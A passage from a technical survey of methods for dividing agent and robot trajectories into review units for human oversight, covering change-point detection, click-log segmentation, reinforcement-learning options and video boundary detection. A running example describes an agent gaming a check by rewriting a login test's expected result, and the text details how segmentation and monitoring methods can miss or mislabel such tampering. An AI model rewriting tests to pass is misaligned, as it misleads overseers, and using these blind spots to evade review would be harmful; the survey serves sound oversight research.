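The random baseline shows how much the tolerance helps, and PELT does far better. However, scripted robots may make sharper transitions than people do. Yu and colleagues could not repeat the test on demonstrations by human operators because those had no reference boundaries.

They also varied β. On their training demonstrations, which last 115 steps on average, a β of 2 gave 5.10 change points per demonstration, a β of 4 gave 3.57, and a β of 8 gave 1.82. The trained robots succeeded about equally often with all three (33.1%, 33.0% and 32.8%), so β hardly matters for training the robots. But a reviewer would get about six segments per demonstration with a β of 2 and about three with a β of 8, and the training results don't show which is better for review.

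Several other groups combine change points with additional cues. *FOCI Policy* (2026) covers tasks such as placing a bottle on a rack, where the arm first moves freely and then has to move precisely relative to another object. It ends the precise part when the gripper opens or closes, or at the end of the demonstration, and starts it at the last PELT change point before that. This seems sensible, since a recorded gripper command is more reliable than an inferred boundary. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) cites earlier work in which noisy force sensors caused over-segmentation and Bayesian online detection filtered out the false boundaries. Its own method looks for one division that fits all demonstrations of a task, which makes the results more consistent. This could be a problem for oversight, because the run that matters most may be one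 that doesn't follow the usual division.

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using change points for review. It uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to choose the better of two robot runs from selected frames rather than whole videos. The selection includes the first and last frames, plus frames from change points, near-stops and abrupt movements. The vision-language model can't judge what happens between these frames, so its choice depends on which frames the detectors select. *PRIMT* partly makes up for this by giving a second model each run's numerical record as text. Other researchers apply change detection to numerical summaries of the video frames themselves.

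### Clicks and keystrokes

Actions on a computer, such as clicks and pastes, have no natural scale the way a robot arm's speed does, so the analyst has to invent numbers to represent them.

In *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, Hao and Li (2026) try to find repeated routines in records of people's clicking and typing and turn them into written skills for agents. They describe each action with 15 numbers: ten for its type (click, type, scroll and so on), two for its position on the screen, and one each for the time, the length of any text and the amount of scrolling. They treat these numbers as a point in space, measure the distance between each action and the one before, and cut wherever the distance exceeds a threshold. The rule has no penalty for adding cuts and compares only neighbouring actions. It also ignores what is on the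 screen and what the text says.

The best threshold on their main dataset was 1.545. A switch from one type of action to another changes two features by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The rule therefore cuts at a switch of type only if something else also changes noticeably, such as the pointer moving about 60% of the screen's width. Two clicks in opposite corners of the screen are also about 1.41 apart, ignoring the small difference in time, so two clicks in a row will almost never produce a cut, even if the first finishes one job and the second starts another.

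Hao and Li tested the rule on 2,000 synthetic office workflows with known boundaries. Recall was 0.803, precision 0.419 and F1 0.538. For every 100 true boundaries, the rule found about 80 and added about 111 false ones. It still beats cutting after every action, which by the dataset's totals would have a precision of about 0.16 and an F1 of about 0.28. Hao and Li attribute the false boundaries to ordinary behaviour within a single skill, such as clicking in a box before typing, moving between distant parts of the screen, scrolling while reading, and pasting text halfway through transferring data.

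The same threshold did badly on 1,000 real map-navigation records from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Every cut it made was correct, but it found only 10% of the boundaries. A threshold of 0.603 would have raised F1 from 0.119 to 0.851, but Hao and Li acknowledge that they could find that number only by using the correct answers. A team monitoring a new kind of agent won't have those, and a threshold tuned on its old agents could leave nearly everything in one segment with no sign of a problem.

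Over-segmentation is easier to repair than under-segmentation, since a second program or a person can merge neighbouring segments. Another risk is that Hao and Li's next stage discards the order of the actions, because it summarises each segment by the average and spread of its features. Many of the resulting groups were easy to recognise as skills, such as editing a document. In the login run, however, such a summary could not distinguish an agent that changed a test after seeing it fail from one that corrected the test first and then ran it. Hao and Li suggest placing boundaries where a model fails to predict the next action, much as event segmentation theory describes for people, but they leave that for future work.

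### Changes in the signal and changes of purpose

Adams and MacKay tried their method on daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, looking for changes in volatility. The algorithm detected the changes, but the researchers themselves added the political events to the chart, marking the start of the OPEC oil embargo and President Nixon's resignation. Change detection always leaves this interpretation to someone else. With an agent, the signal and the agent's purpose can each change without the other.

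The login run has examples of both. Suppose the signal is 1 when the agent edits a file and 0 otherwise. For steps 1 to 12, the signal is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. With squared error as the misfit, the optimal division depends on β as follows.

| β | Segments |
| --- | --- |
| Above 0.92 | 1–12 |
| Between 0.42 and 0.92 | 1–3, 4–6, 7–12 |
| Below 0.42 | 1–3, 4–6, 7–8, 9, 10–12 |

The middle setting produces what looks like a reasonable outline of the run, but it hides the test change. Isolating a single step takes two cuts, one on each side, so the penalty discourages isolating the brief actions that an overseer may need to see. The lowest setting does isolate step 9. But editing the code and editing the test both count as 1, so it would also isolate step 9 if the agent had fixed a typo in the login code instead. On a long run, the reviewer would get a separate segment for every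 small edit between two tests, and nearly all of those edits would be harmless.

If the agent had instead changed the test's expected result at step 6, right after two honest edits to the login code, the signal would still be 1 at each of steps 4 to 6. Change detection would then not place a boundary between the code edits and the test edit, however small the penalty.

The analyst could improve the signal by adding a feature that records whether the edited file contains tests. The step would then stand out even among other edits. Every legitimate correction to a test would stand out too, but a reviewer could probably handle those. The larger problem is that the analyst must have thought of test tampering beforehand, and would need separate features for deleted branches, copied passwords, and so on.

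Fixed rules can also supply context. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) divides coding runs into five phases and labels an edit by what came before it, so an edit after a failed test counts as "debugging". This would separate step 9 from the testing around it, which many change detectors would fail to do. But the "debugging" label would also make a reviewer less likely to look at the step.

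Telling whether an agent repaired the program or rewrote the test requires reading the edit. *FileGram* (2026), which studies records of how people and agents work with files, considered detecting phases with a sliding window but rejected this as too coarse to separate different episodes within one phase. The paper instead gave a language model the list of events and asked it where the focus shifted.

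## Do skills discovered by reinforcement learning make good review units?

An overseer can't tell from a shift in a signal what the agent was trying to do. Reinforcement learning offers units with a purpose. Researchers often give an agent reusable skills, such as opening a door, so it can choose among a few skills rather than hundreds of small movements. If each skill has a clear start and end, a reviewer could check the agent's behaviour one skill at a time.

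### Options and the four rooms

Sutton, Precup and Singh set out the standard formal version in 1999. An **option** is a skill with three parts:

- a start set, meaning the states in which the agent may begin the skill (a state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as its square on a grid)
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the skill ends in each state.

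A higher-level policy picks an option, the agent follows it until the option's stopping rule ends it, and the higher-level policy picks again. Each point where one option ends and the next begins is a boundary in the trajectory. If the agent's software logs these choices, nobody has to infer the boundaries.

The usual illustration of options is a grid of four rooms, with a doorway between each room and the next. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues, 2020) describes the options that Sutton and his co-authors wrote for this grid by hand. Each room has two options, one leading to the clockwise doorway and one to the anticlockwise doorway. Each option can start anywhere in the room, follows the shortest path to its doorway, and always stops there and nowhere else.

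Suppose an agent has to reach a square two rooms away. It takes five steps to the first doorway, six to the second and three more to the goal. The first two segments are steps 1–5 and 6–11. No doorway option leads to the goal, so the agent finishes with single actions. The framework treats a single action as an option that lasts one step, so steps 12, 13 and 14 are three segments. A reviewer would probably want to merge them.

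Writing options by hand requires someone who knows the environment. Option discovery is the attempt to construct them from experience instead.

### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a state that an agent has to pass through to get from one part of its environment to another. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, describe the general recipe:

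1. Draw the states as a network, with a link between any two that are one step apart.
2. Score each state by how much it resembles a bottleneck.
3. Reward the agent for reaching a high-scoring state, and train a policy on that reward.
4. Save the policy as an option that stops at that state.

A common score is a state's betweenness, which counts the shortest routes between other states that pass through it. For example, two rooms, each two squares by two, might be joined by a doorway square between a corner of one and a corner of the other. If two squares have two equally short routes between them, each route counts as half.

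| State | Betweenness |
| --- | --- |
| Doorway | 16 |
| Square beside the doorway | 15.5 |
| Either square next to that one | 3 |
| Far corner | 0.5 |

The doorway scores 16 because every route from one of the four squares on the left to one of the four on the right goes through it. The squares beside it score almost as much, so the method finds the area around the doorway more reliably than the doorway itself. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) reports the same order for subgoals ranked by the planning effort they save, with the bottleneck first and the states next to it second.

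Another score, diverse density, is highest for states that appear in successful runs but not in failed ones. It takes the outcome into account, which seems closer to what an overseer needs, but it can also be high for states that agents reach by cheating. If many agents attempt the login task and only those that rewrite the test pass, the highest-scoring state would be "test rewritten". Step 9 would get its boundary, but the rewritten test would also be used as a milestone that agents are trained to reach.

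Bottleneck methods also depend on the agent returning to the same states, as it does on a small grid. A coding agent rarely sees exactly the same files and messages twice, so its log would form a single chain. Betweenness is always highest in the middle of a chain, regardless of what happened there. Klissarov and colleagues say most of these methods struggle with large or continuous environments.

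### Skills from the environment's connections

A second family of methods uses the layout of the whole environment. Many of them rely on the successor representation, which Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, propose as a general basis for discovering options. It describes each state by where the agent tends to go from there. For a starting state *s* and another state *s′*, it records the expected number of visits to *s′*, with later visits counting for less:

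ψ(*s*, *s′*) = the expected sum, over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …, of γ^*t* for each time *t* at which the agent is in *s′*

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a visit now and another two steps later add up to 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. Two neighbouring squares separated by a wall have different successor representations because the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other.

Eigenoptions turn this information into skills. They use an eigenvector, which here is a list that gives every state a number, with similar numbers for states that the agent can easily move between. Klissarov and colleagues note that the successor representation and a standard matrix of the network's links (the graph Laplacian) have equivalent eigenvectors. For the two small rooms, the simplest form of that matrix gives these numbers along a walk from one far corner to the other:

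−1.00, −0.91, −0.64, 0 (the doorway), 0.64, 0.91, 1.00

At each step, the agent's reward is the increase in this number, so it learns to walk from the far corner of the left room to the far corner of the right one. In the original version, the option stops in that last corner, where the agent can expect no more reward from any action. The agent doesn't stop at the doorway, even though the largest rewards come on either side of it. A reviewer would get a single segment with the doorway in the middle, whereas a bottleneck method would have put a boundary there.

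Eigenoptions are meant for exploration, so it makes sense that they cross the whole environment. Machado and colleagues describe discovery as a cycle in which the agent collects experience, learns a representation, trains an option from it, and then explores again with the new option. In their pinball example, the first option takes the agent to the edge of the region it has visited, and the agent gets further in the next round of exploration. But a skill set that grows this way is awkward for review, because the same movement may belong to different units before and after new options are added.

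Practical versions often replace the stopping rule with a small, constant probability of stopping at each step. The resulting boundaries fall at random, so they don't indicate that the agent has finished anything.

### Inferring which skill produced each action

A third family starts from recorded trajectories, which makes it the most natural choice for an overseer who didn't build the agent. These methods assume that a hidden, or "latent", skill produced each action, and they try to work out which one. Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, use the following generative model, an imagined procedure that could have produced the record:

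1. Pick a skill.
2. Draw an action from that skill's policy for the current state.
3. Let the environment produce the next state.
4. Draw whether the skill stops, with a probability that depends on the skill and the new state.
5. If it stops, return to 1. Otherwise, return to 2 with the same skill.

Suppose an agent moves east twice, then north twice. The "east" skill moves east 90% of the time and north 10%, and the "north" skill does the reverse. The model picks each skill with equal probability, and a skill has a 20% chance of stopping after each move. Multiplying the probabilities gives the following.

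| Hidden skills | Probability of these skills and moves |
| --- | --- |
| "East" for all four moves | 0.0021 |
| "East" for two moves, then "north" for two | 0.0210 |
| A newly picked skill for every move | 0.0003 |

The second explanation is about ten times as likely as the first and 64 times as likely as the third, so the best boundary is at the turn.

In practice, the algorithm has to learn the skills as well. The ideal would be to maximise log *p*(τ), where *p*(τ) is the probability of the recorded trajectory τ added up over every possible sequence of hidden skills and stops, written ζ. This is usually too much to compute. Instead, the algorithm learns a second distribution, *q*, that guesses ζ from the trajectory, and it maximises a quantity that can never exceed the ideal one:

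log *p*(τ) ≥ average under *q* of [log *p*(τ, ζ) − log *q*(ζ | τ)]

The right-hand side rises when the inferred skills make the recorded actions more likely, and falls when those skills diverge from the model's prior distribution over skills. No term measures whether a person could understand the skills or whether the actions did harm.

In most of these methods, *q* takes the whole trajectory as input, including what happened after the step in question. *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) infers the current skill from past steps only, as a live monitor would have to.

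Analysts usually have to fix the number of skills in advance. Villecroze and colleagues avoid this with a Bayesian nonparametric model, which allows infinitely many skills but gives most of them a tiny share of the total. The first skill gets a random fraction of the total, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on. A setting called α controls how large these fractions tend to be. With α at 1, the first three skills get average shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With α at 4, they get 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, leaving more for later skills. The resulting skills performed as well as those from versions with a carefully tuned number of skills, but the analyst's choice of α still influences how many skills the method finds.

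Inverse reinforcement learning adds an estimate of what the agent was pursuing, by inferring a reward that would explain its behaviour. Cockcroft and colleagues combined it with nonparametric segmentation in the four rooms. They used a trained program to generate 5,000 trajectories between random starts and goals, then ran the segmentation for an hour, which produced four skills, each with its own reward. They then learned a start set and a stopping rule for each skill from the places where its segments began and ended. Every stopping point was in or within one step of a doorway area, and a new agent learned about as well with these options as with the handwritten ones.

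This method comes closer than the others to dividing a run by purpose, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the login run, "repair the login" and "make the test pass" explain steps 1–8 equally well, and step 9 is the first that distinguishes them. A method that could represent the second reward might explain all twelve steps with it, and would then place no boundary before the test change. Cockcroft and colleagues also discarded trajectories with rare end points to get clean skills, but an overseer might want to look at those trajectories first.

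### What sets the length of a segment

The turn was easy to find in the east-north example because each skill had a fixed preference for one direction. But if the skills, the stopping rules and the choice of skill all depend on the agent's location, the same run can be explained in several ways. One skill could cover the whole run, going east to the corner and then north. The agent could also switch skills once, at the corner, or choose a skill again at every step. If each move still has a 90% chance of being the recorded one, all three explanations give the trajectory a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so we can't tell from the recorded actions whether the run has one segment, two or four.

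A similar problem arises when an agent learns its options from reward. Klissarov and colleagues describe the option-critic, a method that trains policies and stopping rules together to earn as much reward as possible. Its options tend to shrink to a single step, or else the agent uses one option for the whole run, and both outcomes are useless for dividing the run into review units. Either can happen without lowering the reward, because single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind.

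Researchers prevent this by adding a regulariser, an extra term that favours some solutions over others. The option-critic uses a fixed penalty for switching options, called the deliberation cost. If carrying on with an option is worth 5.0 and switching is worth 5.2, the agent should switch when there is no penalty and carry on when the penalty is 0.5. A higher penalty makes segments longer, much as it does in PELT. Klissarov and colleagues regard a more general solution as an open problem.

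A method called LOVE penalises each new skill by the number of bits needed to name it. Frequent skills need fewer bits. A skill that accounts for half of all segments takes 1 bit each time it starts, and one that accounts for a thousandth takes about 10. LOVE minimises the total number of bits while requiring the skills to explain the data at least reasonably well. This is a sensible way to find common patterns, but it penalises treating rare behaviour as a separate skill. If an agent edited a test once among thousands of ordinary edits, giving that edit its own skill would barely improve the overall fit, so LOVE would probably label it as ordinary editing.

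*Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery* (Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury, 2019) controls the number of segments more directly, by letting the user choose the number of subgoals. The method first cuts each expert trajectory into that many equal parts and trains a classifier to recognise each part from the agent's state. It then relabels the states, keeping the parts in order, and repeats until the labels settle. With three subgoals, the login run would first be cut into steps 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. The fixed order suits a maze that the agent crosses once, but the method cannot label a return to earlier work, such as step 9 of the login run, where the agent goes back to editing after testing.

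### What the objectives reward

Klissarov and colleagues rate 15 families of skill discovery methods on how far each helps with exploration, transfer to new tasks, and credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a result). They don't rate the methods on interpretability, though they discuss it as a possible benefit, since a robot's behavior is easier to follow as skills like "reach the stairs" than as forces at its joints.

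Experiments also judge options by how much they improve learning. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used four discovered options because that number gave the best learning performance. The options didn't improve learning in tasks with two rooms and helped most in tasks with five. A reviewer might still find the doorway a useful place to divide a two-room run, and could be baffled by an option that speeds up learning in five rooms.

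DIAYN's objective comes closest to rewarding clarity. It trains skills so that a second network can tell them apart by the states they visit, but that network might rely on differences no person would notice. Skills from any of these methods could still happen to suit a reader, but someone would have to test them with people.

There is some encouraging evidence for bottlenecks. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) studied how 806 people chose subgoals on 30 networks. Betweenness matched their choices better than any other model in the comparison. However, the participants were breaking up tasks for themselves, and a good place to pause when planning a route isn't necessarily a good place to start checking what someone else did.

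Studies in which people judge an agent's discovered skills are hard to find. In the closest one, *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) worked with simple video games. They began with a list of terms users would understand, such as "next to the monster" and "monster is alive". They used these terms to describe every state in an agent's run, merged consecutive states with the same description, and treated each remaining change as a candidate capability. They then tested the agent on further tasks to find out when it could use each capability and what the effects were. In a user study, people predicted the agent's behaviour faster and more accurately from these capabilities than from its keystrokes.

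This is good evidence that units in a reader's own words help, although individual keystrokes are a weak comparison. The agents followed hand-coded rules or a search algorithm, so the study doesn't show whether people would understand options from reinforcement learning. The list of terms also covers only what its writer thought to include, so a list limited to the login code and whether the tests pass would miss the change at step 9.

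### Checking a skill against its stopping rule

The best argument for options is that each one specifies when it can start and when it should stop, so an overseer can check each use against those conditions. For example, a robot's grasping skill can start when an object is within reach and should stop when the gripper holds it. An overseer can check whether the skill started where it was allowed to, whether it ended with the object in the gripper or by running out of time, and whether it took unusually long. A change point can't be checked this way because it has no intended result.

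Some methods make the check more informative. Skill chaining, for example, builds skills backwards from a goal so that each one ends where the next can begin. The agent also learns the probability that a skill will succeed from a given state. An overseer could first review skills that the agent started where success was unlikely, or that failed where success was likely.

Recurring skills could also reduce how much a reviewer has to read. Suppose a 500-step run consists of 40 uses of six skills. A reviewer could study several examples of each skill closely and then check only the start, end and duration of the other uses. This depends on the skills staying the same, and many discovery methods keep changing them as the agent learns. Even a fixed policy may behave differently in a state the reviewer has never seen.

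Klissarov and colleagues value options partly because an agent can reuse a solution "without concern for exactly how it was solved", but an overseer may be very concerned about that. For instance, if the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the cup, checking only the start and end of the option would miss this.

A familiar skill can also be used for a harmful purpose. A robot that has safely picked up a thousand cups could use the same skill to take a patient's medicine. The skill would start, run and stop normally, because the fault is in the decision to use it. In the four rooms, a doorway option would work equally well if the next room were off limits.

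A skill's stopping rule can mislead an overseer, as the login run shows. Suppose the agent has a skill that edits files and runs tests, and that should stop when the login test passes. In steps 4–8, the agent uses the skill to change the login code, and the test still fails. In steps 9–10, it uses the skill again to change the test's expected result, and the test passes. An overseer who checks each use against the stopping rule would flag the honest attempt to fix the code and approve the questionable change to the test.

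The overseer therefore also has to review the agent's higher-level choices of which skill to use, when, and on what. A list of 40 choices from 500 steps is short enough to read in full. But to judge those choices, the overseer also needs the user's instructions and a record of the objects or files that each skill changed, neither of which is in an option's definition.

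## What can video segmentation show about robots and other physical activity?

Video of a robot can record some of what an option's definition leaves out. A log of motor commands shows how the arm moved, while video may also show which cup it picked up and whether it knocked over a glass on the way. But an hour of video at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 frames, so a reviewer needs a program to divide it first.

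### Labels from a list, or boundaries without one

**Temporal action segmentation** labels every video frame with an action from a fixed list, such as "reach" or "pour", and places a boundary wherever the label changes. **Generic event boundary detection** marks the boundaries between events without using a list of actions or naming the segments.

A fixed list of labels suits work specified in advance. *RoboSubtaskNet* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that correspond directly to movements a robot can carry out, such as reach, pick and place. *From Foundation to Application* uses a vision-language model to divide robot video into segments and give each one of 18 action types, the main object and a short instruction.

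Researchers usually report three scores for this kind of labelling. Frame accuracy is the share of frames with the right label. The edit score compares the order of the labels and ignores how long each one lasts. Segment F1 counts a predicted segment as correct if it overlaps enough with a true segment of the same label. Suppose a 100-frame video shows a robot reach for a cup, grasp it, carry it and release it, and a program labels one frame in the middle of "carry" as "grasp". Frame accuracy is 99%, but the edit score is only 67 out of 100, because two of the program's six segments don't belong. Someone who read only the labels would think the robot had grasped the cup twice.

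*VidParse* (Gupta, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this flicker with a task graph, a map of which actions followed which in the training videos. The system never outputs a transition that is missing from the graph. On EgoPER, a set of first-person cooking videos, it labelled 80.7% of frames correctly as the video arrived, with an edit score of 88.7. An earlier live system labelled 76.6% correctly, with an edit score of 65.5.

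The task graph is a problem for oversight, however. If a cook does two steps in an order that never occurred in training, the system can't output that order, only one that the graph allows. EgoPER contains 173 videos with mistakes as well as 216 normal ones, but Gupta and colleagues tested only on the normal ones.

### Comparing frames

Boundary detectors without a list often start from a network already trained on a large collection of images or video. The network turns each frame, or each short stretch of frames, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content. If the embeddings before a moment resemble each other but not those after it, something visible has probably changed.

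Kang et al. and Gupta et al. both look for such moments in a table of similarities between pairs of frames. At each possible cut, the program takes a few frames from each side, adds up the similarities within each side, and subtracts the similarities across the cut. For example, suppose frames 1–4 show an empty gripper and frames 5–8 show it holding a cup. Frames with the same content have a similarity of 1, and other pairs have 0.2. The program takes two frames from each side and counts every pair in both orders and each frame with itself.

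| Possible cut | Within sides | Across the cut | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After frame 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| After frame 3 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| After frame 4 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| After frame 5 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The score peaks after frame 4, so the boundary goes there.

Casanova, Brodjian and Perona (2026), in *Training-Free Temporal Abstraction for General Video Understanding*, instead treat the embeddings as a signal and run change-point detection on it, with a penalty for each cut. They also tried cutting wherever two neighbouring half-second windows were unusually dissimilar. That simpler rule averaged an F1 of 0.472 on Kinetics-GEBD, the benchmark of short clips, compared with 0.839 for the full method.

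### Cutting at a surprise

Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026), in *Worth Remembering*, cut where new video doesn't fit the recent past, much as event segmentation theory describes for people. They wanted a robot to decide which moments to store in memory. Each embedding covers the latest 64 frames and contains 1,024 numbers. For each number, the program keeps the mean and standard deviation of the previous 64 values and calculates

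surprise = the average, over all 1,024 numbers, of |new value − recent mean| ÷ recent standard deviation

If one number has stayed around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a new value of 0.5 contributes 3 to the average because it is three standard deviations away. The program marks a boundary wherever surprise peaks far enough above its median. It doesn't need human-marked boundaries or later frames, so it can run while the robot is working.

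On long outdoor recordings, a system that stored the surprising moments correctly answered 79.6% of questions about the robot's experience. It correctly answered 76.1% when it stored the same number of moments at fixed intervals or at random. The gain is modest, but the method stored only 1.7% of the frames.

### Asking a vision-language model

The most direct approach is to show a vision-language model timestamped frames and ask where the boundaries are. Kang and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro at four frames per second. The model found only 55% of the true boundaries, though 85% of the boundaries it proposed were correct. Comparing embeddings found 75% of the true boundaries, and 69% of the boundaries it proposed were correct.

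They then gave the model the boundaries from the embedding method and let it add, move or delete them. Precision stayed at 69% and recall rose to 81%, so the model was more useful for improving an existing list of boundaries than for making one from scratch. Google has released stronger models since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might miss fewer boundaries.

### Scores on short clips

Researchers usually test boundary detectors on Kinetics-GEBD and on TAPOS, a set of Olympic sports videos. In TAPOS, the boundaries separate parts of one action, such as the running, jumping and landing in a triple jump. The table gives F1 at a tolerance of 5% of the clip's length and the average F1 over ten tolerances from 5% to 50%. DyBDet is a 2024 system trained on human-marked boundaries, and the live prediction-error system is by Jung and colleagues.

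| Method | Learned from marked boundaries? | Kinetics-GEBD, 5% | Kinetics-GEBD, average | TAPOS, 5% | TAPOS, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DyBDet | Yes | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.625 | 0.747 |
| Embeddings plus vision-language model | No | 0.745 | 0.865 | – | – |
| Embeddings with change points | Only to set the penalty | 0.699 | 0.839 | 0.312 | 0.448 |
| Prediction error, live | Yes | 0.620 | 0.748 | 0.394 | 0.547 |
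| Surprise, live | No | 0.612 | 0.833 | 0.260 | 0.423 |
| Boundaries copied from other videos | No | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.158 | 0.314 |

Trained systems are still improving. *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (2026) reports that adding a component that compares frames raised one system's F1 at 5% tolerance by 2.5 percentage points on Kinetics-GEBD and 8.4 on TAPOS.

Gorlo and colleagues describe their method as better than supervised ones, but their comparison omits DyBDet and other strong systems. Even against the supervised systems they include, their method leads only at tolerances of 15% and above. The averages overstate every method's accuracy because they include a tolerance of 50%, at which a boundary in a ten-second clip can be five seconds off and still count as correct.

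The drop on TAPOS probably matters more to someone reviewing robots. At 5% tolerance, surprise and embeddings with change points both score less than half of what they do on Kinetics-GEBD, while DyBDet scores about a fifth lower. Gorlo and colleagues point out that placing boundaries in TAPOS takes knowledge of the sport. Robot video is likely to be similar, since the same arm works at the same table throughout and the important divisions depend on the task. A team that wants those divisions will probably have to mark them in some of its own video first.

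### A model among ten human judges

Kang and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ten people who accepted or rejected 100 proposed boundaries in long videos. They measured each person's agreement with the majority of the other nine, and the model's agreement with the majority of all ten. The model's kappa was 0.394, sixth among the eleven judges, and the people's ranged from 0.248 to 0.534.

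The model's agreement with people rose to a kappa of 0.721 on the 23 proposals where everyone gave the same answer. However, it rejected 41% of the boundaries that most people accepted, so a reviewer who relied on it would get longer segments than most people would choose.

This comparison covers only the judging of boundaries that another program has proposed. If that program misses a transition, the model can't evaluate it. The complete method still scored 0.83 on segment F1, where a match requires an overlap of at least half, on the 13 hours of video that the researchers marked by hand. Cutting the video into the same number of equal parts scored 0.25.

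### Where action prediction fails

A program can also look for surprises in what the actor does rather than in the picture. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, do this with recordings of people playing Minecraft. Their method, skill boundary detection, uses a network that predicts the player's next action from the video so far. At each moment the program does the following:

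1. It calculates the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the action the player actually took.
2. It compares this loss with the average since the last boundary.
3. If the loss exceeds the average by more than a set amount, it places a boundary and clears the network's memory.

Suppose the network gives three actions in a row a probability of 90% and the next one 2%. The losses are 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 and 3.91. The last is about 2.9 above the average of all four, so with a threshold of 2, the method would place a boundary before the fourth action. The method assumes that players rarely switch skills, act predictably while using one, and do something unlikely under the old skill when they switch.

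Deng and colleagues divided about 1,000 hours of play into 130,000 segments and used them to retrain two controllers, programs that turn an instruction or a sample video into game actions. The original controllers had learned from segments of fixed or random length. Retraining raised average performance on 12 basic skills by 63.7% for one controller and 52.1% for the other. These are averages of relative gains, so a few large improvements strongly affect them. One skill went from 30% success to 80%, a relative gain of 167%, while another fell from 97% to 88%. On longer tasks, agents that used the controllers improved by 11.3% and 20.8%.

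The experiment shows that these segments are better for training than arbitrary ones, but Deng and colleagues didn't test whether they match human boundaries or help a reviewer. Their method also fails in ways that matter for review. The loss alone tends to miss item crafting, which involves no sudden mouse movement, so the researchers added boundaries from the game's event log. In combat, the method often produces many very short segments.

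Both failures happen because the boundaries depend on how predictable an action is rather than how much it matters. A familiar skill used to cause harm might therefore produce no boundary.

### Picking up a cup and putting it on a shelf

*Event-Aligned Visual Action Reasoning for World Action Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's run by what happens to the objects. An **interaction event**, such as grasping, releasing or pressing, changes the robot's relationship with an object or its surroundings in a way that matters for the task. A **transition event** moves the robot from one interaction to the next without changing those relationships. The "evidence phase" of an interaction consists of the frames in which the change becomes visible.

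Suppose a robot has to put a blue cup on a shelf, and a camera records the run at ten frames a second for 20 seconds.

| Frames | What the robot does | Type of event | Evidence phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–60 | Reaches towards the cup | Transition | – |
| 61–80 | Closes its gripper on the cup and starts to lift | Interaction | 67–72 |
| 81–150 | Carries the cup to the shelf | Transition | – |
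| 151–175 | Sets the cup down and lets go | Interaction | 160–170 |
| 176–200 | Moves its arm away | Transition | – |

The two interactions take up 45 of the 200 frames and contain both of the changes that determine whether the task succeeds, so a reviewer with little time could sensibly start there. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) groups grasping, carrying and releasing one object into a single segment, so frames 61–175 would instead become one entry, perhaps "move the cup to the shelf". That works well for a table of contents, but it would make a clumsy grasp hard to find.

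Yang and colleagues use their division to train robots that predict future video before they act. They tested it in a simulator on 35 tasks with moving objects. A robot that learned from moments spaced evenly through each demonstration succeeded 29.2% of the time. Dividing the same number of moments among events raised success to 39.6%, and also keeping every frame of the evidence phases raised it to 42.8%. A version with 27% more moments than the 42.8% version, but fewer from the evidence phases, succeeded only 36.2% of the time. So the frames around a change of contact seem especially informative, at least to a robot learning the task.

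The results on a physical robot are less clear. In 25 attempts at each of three tasks, the robot succeeded 13, 7 and 14 times, compared with 11, 6 and 16 with the earlier model. These differences are too small to show which model is better.

Event-aligned division also needs information beyond the video. Yang and colleagues set boundaries using the simulator's contact reports, the gripper's readings and the benchmark's success tests. A language model drafted a specification of the important objects and events for each task, and the researchers corrected it. An overseer of a physical robot would have to get the same information from sensors or infer it from the video.

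The specification also determines what counts as an interaction. If the arm knocks over a glass in frames 81–150, the run still has the same five segments, because the glass isn't part of the task. The accident would be in a segment labelled "transition", which a hurried reviewer would probably skip.

### What force and touch sensors add

Some faults leave no visible trace. Suppose the robot squeezes the cup hard enough to weaken it. The video could look the same as a normal run, and every method that relies on the picture would put the boundaries in the same places.

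Force sensors can detect much of what video misses. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested which sensors reveal why a simulated robot failed. Force and gripper readings identified the cause of a failed grasp with 98.6% accuracy, while an image from before the attempt did no better than chance. When the robot failed to detect an object, images identified the cause with 91% accuracy, since they can show dim light or an empty table. For robots that lift with suction, *Cortex 2.0* (2026) adds vacuum pressure readings, which reveal a weak hold that a camera can't detect.

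A peak in force is a good reason for a reviewer to look at a moment, but it is not enough to call it a fault. In an example from *CoTacWAM* (2026), a robot pushing a part into a socket meets resistance both when the part seats correctly and when something blocks it. The paper's detector therefore uses the recent history of force and movement, and reports a failure only if the signs persist.

Touch sensors also help when the robot's own hand or another object hides the contact from the camera. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), a robot succeeded more often on three contact-heavy tasks with touch sensors than with a wrist camera. The benefit was smaller for placing objects, and the study used only one robot and one type of sensor.

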